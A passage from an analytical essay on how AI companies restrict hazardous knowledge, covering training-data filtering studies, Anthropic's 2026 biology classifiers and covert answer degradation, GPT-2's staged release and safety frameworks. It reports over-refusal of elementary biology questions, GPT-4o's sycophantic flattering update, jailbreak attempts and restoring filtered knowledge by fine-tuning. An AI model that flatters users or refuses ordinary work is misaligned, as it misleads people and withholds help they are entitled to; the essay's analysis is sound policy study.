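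Evo 2 also has no unfiltered version, so its scores can't show how much ability the exclusion removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a different family of models, protein models of five sizes trained with and without viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. If the trend continues in larger models, the same filter will deprive virologists of more predictive ability with each generation, even though the filtered model also improves and its users may see only the improvement.

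The loss was also uneven, falling mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models had been best at those. An HIV researcher could lose a useful tool while colleagues who study some other viruses notice little change. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions, not research results, and they didn't test specialists.

In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the harmless work at stake. They tested 66 genome models, including Evo 2, on tasks such as identifying a virus's family and the kind of host it infects, which health agencies need to do when an unknown virus appears. The variety of species in the training data mattered more than the size of the model. A small model that they retrained on more diverse data did 67.5% better than the original. This suggests that a developer can't easily make up for viruses missing from the training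 data by building a bigger model.

The Arc Institute disclosed the exclusion in the paper and in its public announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. A virologist who reads either knows to choose another model. But the Institute expects other developers to build applications on Evo 2, and people who use those applications may never read about the training data. Companies that make general-purpose models have usually disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much.

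### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a restriction that it intended users not to notice. It did so in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a 319-page document on the models' abilities and safety. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The restriction covers requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help designing AI chips or the systems that train a model on many computers at once. Anthropic wrote that recent models could speed up their own development, and that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models.

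When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a biology question, the user could see that an older model had taken over. For AI development requests, Fable 5 would instead keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internals. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been degrading roughly 30% of their requests.

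People protested almost as soon as they read the passage. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics could no longer reliably measure the model's abilities or use it for AI research in the public interest. The Next Web (2026) reports that the critics included open-source advocates, who often attack Anthropic, and safety researchers, who often defend it. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was already degrading its work on running AI models efficiently.

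Within two days, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now pass visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and developers who use Claude through their own software would receive a reason for each flagged request. But Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false refusals while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

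### Complaints as a corrective

The episode shows that complaints can change a company's policy very quickly, but most of them were responses to Anthropic's own disclosure rather than to experience with the model. If Anthropic had not described the limits, a researcher who got a poor answer about chip design would have had little reason to suspect a policy. Other companies could conclude that Anthropic's mistake was disclosing the restriction, and keep their own secret.

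Users sometimes notice unannounced changes. Fortune also reports that earlier in 2026 many developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worked less well after the company quietly changed it. Programmers use the tool all day and can often check its work within minutes by running the code, but a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to learn that a suggestion was wrong, and experiments often fail for other reasons. Users also have no earlier version to compare a model with if it never had the missing knowledge.

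The Fable 5 dispute was about AI development, not weapons knowledge, so a similar dispute in biology might go differently. The people affected were experts on language models, and many had large audiences. They could also accuse Anthropic of hampering its competitors, a motive that would be less plausible for a restriction on toxins. Biologists who protested hidden limits on pathogen research would have to argue for access to knowledge that sounds frightening, and would probably get less public support.

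Even the successful protest mainly made the limits visible, and it left open whether Anthropic blocked too many requests about AI development. That question is now easier to answer, because customers can count the blocked requests and show which ones were harmless.

### Too strict once in place, or too rarely used

Users don't complain about a restriction they cannot see, which removes one of the main pressures on a developer to loosen it. Press stories, failed safety tests and government action still push the developer to tighten it. A developer that responds to the pressures it can see will therefore tend to keep a hidden restriction that is too strict, which is a good reason to expect over-restriction where such restrictions exist. Some pressure to loosen remains, because dissatisfied customers may leave without complaining, but the developer will find it hard to tell why they left.

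Developers can also have a legitimate reason to hide a restriction. An attacker who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until the model answers, but may not notice if the model gives a subtly worse answer instead. If hiding the restriction prevents enough attacks, it could be right even though it harms honest users more than a visible restriction would. None of these studies measured how often hidden restrictions prevent attacks.

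Developers may also use filtering too little because its effects are hard to predict and a mistake is expensive. They can change a classifier's threshold after release, but they have to choose a data filter before training, and can't be sure of its effects until they have paid for the training. One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers was the best of six at recognising harmful documents in a preliminary test, but when they added it to their filter and trained a model, the model's score on hazardous questions went up slightly. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may also change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

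Developers may also choose filters that are too weak. General test scores are easy to measure and help sell a model, so a company may accept only a filter that lowers none of them. The filter that Chen and colleagues selected met that standard but left two-thirds of the model's advantage on hazardous questions. A stricter filter might have been better for society even if it lowered the chemistry score by a point or two. The two language-model studies illustrate opposite risks, since O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much text when in doubt.

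Removed knowledge may be easier to restore than it seems. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost ability by training their filtered models further on viral proteins, with a small fraction of the original effort, though the models became slightly worse at other proteins. The effort grew with the size of the model, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. A company that keeps its model private can use this method to correct an excessive filter without starting again. If anyone can download the model, a virologist can restore the missing knowledge, but so can an attacker with the right data and skills. The filter then prevents less harm, while users without those skills still lack the knowledge.

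A company could also remove knowledge from its public model and still provide it to specialists. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, and suggested that developers give trusted users access to a separate database. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines hazardous knowledge to one part of a model. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for approved researchers. Either arrangement would help only specialists who know that the public model lacks something, so the developer would still have to tell them what it had removed.

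## How Claude Fable 5's biology restrictions changed during 2026

Claude Fable 5's biology restrictions are the best-documented case of a developer restricting hazardous knowledge and then revising the restriction. Fortune noted that Anthropic openly redirected biology questions to a weaker model, although it at first planned to hide Fable 5's limits on AI development. Users could therefore complain about the biology blocks, and within two months Anthropic had loosened the biology restrictions.

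### The launch on 9 June

Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer blocking only that narrow range. It was worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for very risky research, and the models had become much better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations.

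In one test behind the decision, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus that gene therapies use to deliver genes. Fable 5's underlying model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Scientists designing gene therapies need such predictions, as would someone designing a dangerous virus.

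Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes a more worrying result. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With only six teams, and none working without the model, the exercise can't show how much the model contributed, but it suggests that the model could replace some rare expertise.

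Anthropic had already set two thresholds for this kind of risk. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it found the judgment about the higher threshold much less clear than for earlier models.

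The company therefore had evidence beyond a frightening scenario. Vivid scenarios may still have influenced the result, because some of the experts who developed attack plans with the model also graded the feasibility of those plans, and people who have just spent hours on a plan may find it more believable.

None of this explains why the system blocked elementary biology questions. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 did not answer "What are mitochondria?" or questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. Biology textbooks explain mitochondria, so withholding Fable 5's answer from an attacker prevents almost no harm.

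Anthropic admitted on the day of the launch that the safeguards were stricter than they should ideally be. To release the model sooner, it had focused on making the classifiers catch as much as possible and left precision for later. It reported that safeguards of all kinds triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists could have met a fallback in almost every session without changing that average much.

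### Eighteen days offline

The US export order of 12 June led Anthropic to take both models offline three days after the launch. The order remained in force until 30 June. Anthropic said it concerned the cybersecurity safeguards, so it did not directly involve biology.

The published evidence about those safeguards was mixed. Anthropic had offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. In September, Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.

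The order caused Anthropic an immediate commercial loss. It covered 11 of the 14 days, from 9 to 22 June, when the company had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge. Even after officials lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, according to a notice on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

The order made Anthropic lose sales as soon as misuse was feared. It therefore raised h, the share of the harm that the company counts, and gave the company a reason to restrict too much.

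That reason probably wasn't the main one, because Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards about five weeks after the order ended, and the cybersecurity safeguards less than four weeks after that. The government kept some influence, since it partnered with Anthropic to develop the company's access programme for vetted biologists.

### What blocked users noticed

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Silicon Canals, a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that new Claude Code sessions triggered the classifier on essentially the first turn.

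Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Someone who works on infectious disease could therefore trigger a block by opening a project folder, without typing anything suspicious.

Blocks also disrupted some users more than others. When Fable 5 blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Developers who used the model through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. By August the over-blocking had become a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to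 answer how babies are made".

Anthropic's billing rules weaken one of the usual commercial penalties for blocking too much, because a blocked biology request still brings in money, although the blocked biologist may cancel a subscription. According to Anthropic, customers pay for a biology request even if the classifier blocks it before the model has written anything, and if Opus then answers, they pay for that answer too. Anthropic does this to make it expensive for attackers to probe the safeguards. It does not charge for the same kind of block in cybersecurity.

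The company justifies the charge by noting that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. It defines a false positive as a block that the classifier's rules did not call for. The rules call for blocking drug design, so blocking a chemist who asks for help designing a drug does not count towards the error rate, even if the chemist is honest and the answer would be valuable. A developer can therefore measure a very low rate of false refusals and still restrict far too much, if its rules are too broad.

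### How Anthropic rewrote the classifier

On 6 August Anthropic switched its own products to a new biology classifier, and cloud services such as Amazon's were to follow. The original had been in public use for only about six weeks, because the order had taken the model offline for 18 days.

The classifier learns from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. Anthropic first added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to these rules and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data to match the revised rules, retrained the classifier on it, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

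A classifier learns what to block from examples, so the rules and the training data have to change together. If the old examples included questions about blood tests labeled as biology to block, a new exception would have little effect until Anthropic replaced those examples.

The company illustrates the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests lie between the harmful ones and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. The launch classifier blocked a very wide margin. The new one blocks a narrower margin, but all dual-use and harmful requests are still meant to trigger it.

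In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

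The 85% figure means that the new classifier would block about 15 of every 100 biology requests that the original classifier blocked at launch. If it still catches everything that Anthropic considers dual-use or harmful, at least 85 of those 100 requests were harmless by the company's own standards. If fewer were harmless, the new classifier is letting some dual-use or harmful requests through.

In September, Anthropic described the figure differently, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That could be a much smaller change. If such requests made up 60 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, an 85% cut would remove 51 of them, and total biology fallbacks would fall by only 51%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions.

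Either way, the loss to research probably fell by much less than 85%. As an example with invented values, suppose that 85 of the 100 blocked requests were everyday questions, and that Fable 5's answer to each was worth 10 cents more than the weaker model's. Suppose the other 15 were research questions, with a difference of $5 each. The update would then reduce the number of blocks, which is easy to count, by 85%, but it would reduce the total loss by only about 10%, from $83.50 to $75.

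### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a decision to accept more risk in exchange for better defence, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 may search software for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose, but it may not write programs that exploit them.

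In biology, Fable 5.1 kept the safeguards from August. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports another crop-protection exercise, this time with five biologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Biology experts who had tested both Fable 5.1 and its predecessor rated the new model's help as equal or lower. Anthropic nevertheless judged Fable 5.1 modestly more capable overall, but still below the higher threshold.

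The restrictions had changed little by November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the next version, says that many biology queries still go automatically to less capable models, but gives no new figure for how many. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, even though Anthropic has since released the stronger Opus 5.5.

That choice makes each remaining fallback worse for honest users. On *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which tests how well AI agents carry out scientific work on a computer, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's own runs. A scientist who got Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 in August may have lost very little on such work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% in November. The test covers more than biology, so it is only a rough guide, but the gap between the model biologists get and the one everyone else gets has clearly grown.

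The fallback matters just as much for attackers, because sending them to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model helps them less. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions that include images. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. Human experts averaged 0.221. If an attacker mainly needed answers to questions like these, switching them from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would give almost no protection.

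The scores suggest that the benefit of the restriction comes from a limited range of advanced work, and that blocking ordinary virology questions adds less. They don't show that the restriction is pointless, because Opus 5 has its own safety systems and may block the request again. Anthropic was also most worried about long research projects to develop new weapons, which a test of separate questions can't measure.

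### Fear of catastrophe

The launch restrictions fit the view that developers restrict too much because catastrophes are vivid. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology for fear of catastrophic misuse, and its later rules treat many of those blocks as unnecessary.

The view fits the following months less well, because Anthropic let most everyday questions through within two months. It had said on launch day that it hoped to narrow the block. The view fits professional research better, because that restriction was still in place in November. In June the company expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks, but by 1 September it had enrolled only its first participants.

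That delay is still weak evidence of a mistake. In its tests, Anthropic found the most dangerous abilities in virology and molecular design, so any careful developer would loosen the restrictions on those fields last.

### Pressure from customers

There is better evidence that complaints influenced the changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* gives no figures for lost customers, but it cites Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla may benefit when customers spread their work around, because routing companies direct requests to different AI models. The criticism also came from software developers, who were probably more concerned about cybersecurity blocks than biology.

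Anthropic's statements are stronger evidence. In its September announcement, Anthropic presents the changes to safeguards, along with lower prices and new privacy options, as a response to customer feedback. On its help page, it asks users to report wrong blocks and promises to use the reports to narrow the safeguards. Honest users have good reason to send these reports, but an attacker who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it, so this channel can only lead to looser restrictions.

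Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days by default, and uses them to look for both attacks and mistaken blocks. This reduces the imbalance, but the company still has to recognise attacks among a very large number of ordinary conversations, whereas users report mistaken blocks themselves.

Which restrictions Anthropic loosened doesn't show how much the complaints mattered. A company would have reason to start with health and education questions whether it wanted fewer complaints or cared only about risk, because many users ask them and they are the safest to allow. Complaints from drug developers would have been a better test, because meeting them would have meant accepting more danger, but Anthropic did not meet them on the public model.

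### Strictness that bought speed

Anthropic also says it used the broad block because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by "weeks or months". Only Anthropic knows what the alternative was, and the claim is convenient for the company, but the estimate is plausible because the new classifier took two months to produce.

How much the restriction hurt biologists depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A biologist whose question was blocked in June got an answer from Opus 4.8, which would also have been the best generally available Claude model if Anthropic had delayed the launch. Compared with a delay, biologists suffered little more than annoyance, interrupted work and some fees, and programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner. The restriction looks much worse compared with a launch using the old, narrow classifier, which would have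 given biologists Fable 5's full help from the first day, but would have given the same help to anyone working on a weapon.

The same decision can therefore look cautious or hasty. Anthropic was very strict about biology questions so that it could quickly release a model it considered capable of significantly helping an attacker. Any way around the safeguards would have exposed the public to that danger weeks earlier than necessary. A developer under commercial pressure has good reason to choose this combination, because a broad classifier is quick to build and revenue from other fields starts at once. Competition, which is supposed to cause under-restriction, may in this way cause over-restriction in one field.

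### A more accurate classifier, or only a looser one

The August update might also have been a technical improvement with no trade-off. Anthropic reports that the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and the new rules and training data make this believable. But its diagram also shows that the boundary moved, and we can't tell from a drop in fallbacks how much came from the better classifier and how much from the new boundary.

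Suppose, using invented rates, that the launch classifier blocked 80% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of hazardous ones, which implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2. An 85% cut in blocks on harmless requests would bring that rate down to 12%, and honest users would notice the same improvement however Anthropic achieved it. If Anthropic had only moved the threshold, the classifier would now block 86% of hazardous requests and miss 14% instead of 0.1%. To keep blocking 99.9% of them, it would need a sensitivity of about 4.3.

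Telling the two apart would require a figure for missed harms, which Anthropic did not publish with the August update. It wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That could mean the classifier catches 99.9% of such content or 90%, and for a harm as large as an epidemic, the difference could outweigh all the benefits of the update.

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports the share of harmful examples that the company's cybersecurity classifiers flagged, but it has no equivalent section for biology.

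| | Biology, August | Cybersecurity, September |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reduction | About 85% | About 60% |
| Newly allowed | Everyday health, teaching and clinical questions | Searching source code for vulnerabilities |
| Share of harmful test requests caught | No figure published | All or nearly all |

There may be a good reason for the difference. A detailed account of which hazardous biology requests get through would help attackers, and Anthropic may have run the test and kept the result private. But a single overall percentage would reveal much less, and the company published one for cybersecurity.

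The omission is what the under-restriction view predicts. Customers, journalists and competitors could see that blocks had fallen by 85%, and Anthropic could use that number to win users back, but no outsider could see whether missed harms had risen. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic did check for missed harms in some form and left the most dangerous subjects blocked.

Anthropic has failed to record missed harms before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of biological content and the logging for contractors, so reviewers received no flagged conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 later searched the transcripts for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from the company's own teams. These conversations did not come from public users of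 Fable 5, but the fault shows that a safeguard can fail without anyone complaining, whereas the same number of wrongly blocked conversations would have been noticed within hours.

The public record of misuse can't supply the missing information either. Only one of the cases that Anthropic (2026) described in its September threat report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The report covers only misuse that the company noticed and disrupted up to August, when the new biology classifier was at most a few weeks old.

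Even a published test result could miss changes in a classifier's performance. The cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1 caught so many of the harmful examples that the test could show almost no further improvement. It could still reveal a serious decline, but not a small one on requests harder than those in the test. For biology, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of the June and August classifiers on the same set of requests, written by people trying to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

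## Other decisions by AI companies to restrict or release

Fable 5's biology safeguards are one company's work in one field. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented several other decisions in which they could measure some consequences but not others. Some of these decisions were about a whole model or its behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, so they are better evidence of how the two companies decide than of how much biology a model should share.

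### GPT-2 and the charge of excess caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. *OpenAI's GPT-2*, by AbuAssar, quotes the company's statement that it was "not releasing the trained model" because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI gave researchers a much smaller model and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version and, months afterwards, the full model.

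Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic AI researchers called the danger overblown and that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI restricted the model even though it could count these objections but not the misuse that a slower release might prevent.

Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* used GPT-2 as its example of treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI explained that it had once believed AI would become powerful in one sudden jump, which meant the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker models. On this account, OpenAI restricted GPT-2 more than its danger justified because staff were practising for a later model, not because imagining a vivid catastrophe had misled them.

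Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the release and later headed its policy research, rejected this history. He wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each step, and many security experts had thanked it. Brundage worried more that the new account would shift the burden of proof, making concerns look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI's post is less one-sided than his criticism suggests, since it also advises acting before risks fully materialise.

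Delaying the full release of GPT-2 could have been the right decision even though the release did no obvious harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay cost researchers $1 million, and that an immediate release had a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1 billion of harm that a gradual one would have avoided. The expected harm is $2 million, so the delay is worthwhile, even though it will look unnecessary 499 times out of 500. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, which would have been irreversible. Releasing it gradually let OpenAI test whether the danger was real while it could still stop.

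### Benefits that never appear

Joanne Jang's March 2025 essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, offers better evidence that fear of the worst case can make a developer too strict. Jang wrote it to explain OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's new image generator. Staff, Jang wrote, often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when someone could use the memes to offend. Jang thought the question unfair because it assumed that small everyday benefits had to be justified against hypothetical disasters. Jang added that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", while the ideas and innovations they prevent "never materialize simply because we feared the worst-case scenario".

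Jang was making the over-restriction argument from experience inside an AI company. Jang also said that, without clear guidelines, the earlier model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive in themselves. OpenAI replaced blanket refusals with narrower rules. It let public figures opt out of being depicted instead of deciding itself who was important enough to protect, though it kept stricter rules for users under 18.

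Jang's essay is limited as evidence about hazardous knowledge. A company that wrongly allows a meme will usually, at worst, offend somebody, and it can learn from the mistake and change the rule the following week. It could not correct a mistake that led to an engineered epidemic in this way. Jang also gave no figures for the benefits or harm that refusals had prevented, and the essay accompanied the launch of a product that OpenAI's chief executive was promoting for its creative freedom.

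The outcome also only partly fits the over-restriction view. Developers do not always ignore the benefits that their restrictions prevent, since an OpenAI employee who recognised this bias helped to loosen the company's rules. Jang also credited better technical tools for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so some of the loosening may have added little risk.

### An update that users liked

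A month later OpenAI made a mistake in the opposite direction. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The case concerns the model's behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, but OpenAI described in unusual detail which evidence it had and which evidence it followed.

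OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results of automated tests generally looked good, as did those of a trial with a small group of users, which compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. However, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

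OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. It therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote a week later. This closely matches the economic model in which a worker neglects the task that nobody measures. OpenAI had also used users' approval twice, first as a training signal and then as a reason to launch.

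OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could react quickly because a great many people saw the behaviour themselves. An attacker who got useful help with a pathogen would not complain, so the same error in a biology safeguard could last much longer.

But OpenAI already treated biology differently. Tests for direct harm by malicious users could block a launch, and for its most advanced models OpenAI also checked whether they could help with biological weapons and hired people to attack the safeguards. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was not a formal reason to block a launch. Afterwards OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. The case therefore supports the view that developers restrict too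 little most strongly for harms that a company has not yet thought to test for.

### What OpenAI requires before it tracks a danger

Nine days before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI had published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework requires safeguards before the release of any model that could significantly help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI closely tracks a danger under the framework only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can measure it.

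The criterion concerns a model's abilities rather than past disasters, so it can cover an epidemic that has never happened. OpenAI notes that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have not yet occurred. This is evidence against the claim that a developer will act only on damage it has seen.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities from the tracked group to a group for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. It also said that fissile material is hard to get, which limits how much a model can help, and it still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear questions. But the move removed the formal threshold that would have triggered safeguards for a danger that is hard to measure. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's reason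 was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.

The framework also does little to measure benefits. For each risky model, staff compile a report on how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The report is not required to cover the harmless work that the safeguards would block. OpenAI only asks its safety advisers to keep their recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. A committee that followed these rules closely would have to guess how much research would be lost.

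### Looser safeguards when a competitor has none

The same document allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

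There is a sound argument for such a clause, since safeguards prevent less harm when blocked attackers can get the same help from a competitor. But this argument justifies looser safeguards only if attackers can switch to a competitor more easily than researchers can. OpenAI's conditions cover the alternatives available to attackers but not those available to researchers.

The conditions also prevent a race to no safeguards, but they let the least careful competitor set the minimum. Suppose one developer blocks 99% of hazardous requests and another blocks 60%. Under the clause, the stricter developer could in principle go down to 61% if it judged that overall risk would hardly change. If the other then fell to 40%, the minimum would fall too. A series of such steps could add a great deal of risk even if each step added little.

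A clause that permits loosening is weaker evidence than an actual loosening, but it shows that OpenAI planned for the possibility that competition would lead it to loosen its rules. The section on competitors has no clause for raising safeguards when a competitor's are better. More than a year later, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

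### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and gave up a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 policy, it had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers generally took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

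Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason for not committing to pause unilaterally. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

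Anthropic (2026) also cites the difficulty of measuring risk. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests were also too weak to prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

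In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, because it could not show that the risk was low. In 2026, on equally unclear evidence, it declined to promise a pause, which would cost far more. Both decisions are reasonable if the company was weighing expected costs against expected harm. Commercial pressure would also produce both decisions, because the cost of a pause is certain and easy to estimate, while nobody can yet say how much harm a pause would prevent.

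Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the aim is "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome rules with little safety benefit lead staff to follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose, and turn people against safety work in general. He presents the change mainly as a correction of design flaws and denies that it was a sudden reaction to events.

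One of those flaws was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company, which did the measuring itself, had an incentive not to declare it. Such an incentive can lead a developer to restrict too little even when it has good tests.

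Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence that a company without firm rules would have restricted less. Strong resistance to jailbreaks required work from many departments with other priorities, and the company had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its level of protection against chemical and biological misuse without something very like the policy, but is unsure whether that protection was worth all the effort.

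The change did not loosen any restriction on hazardous knowledge, and less than four months later Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader biology blocks than before. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. They also note that the previous version already had a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny.

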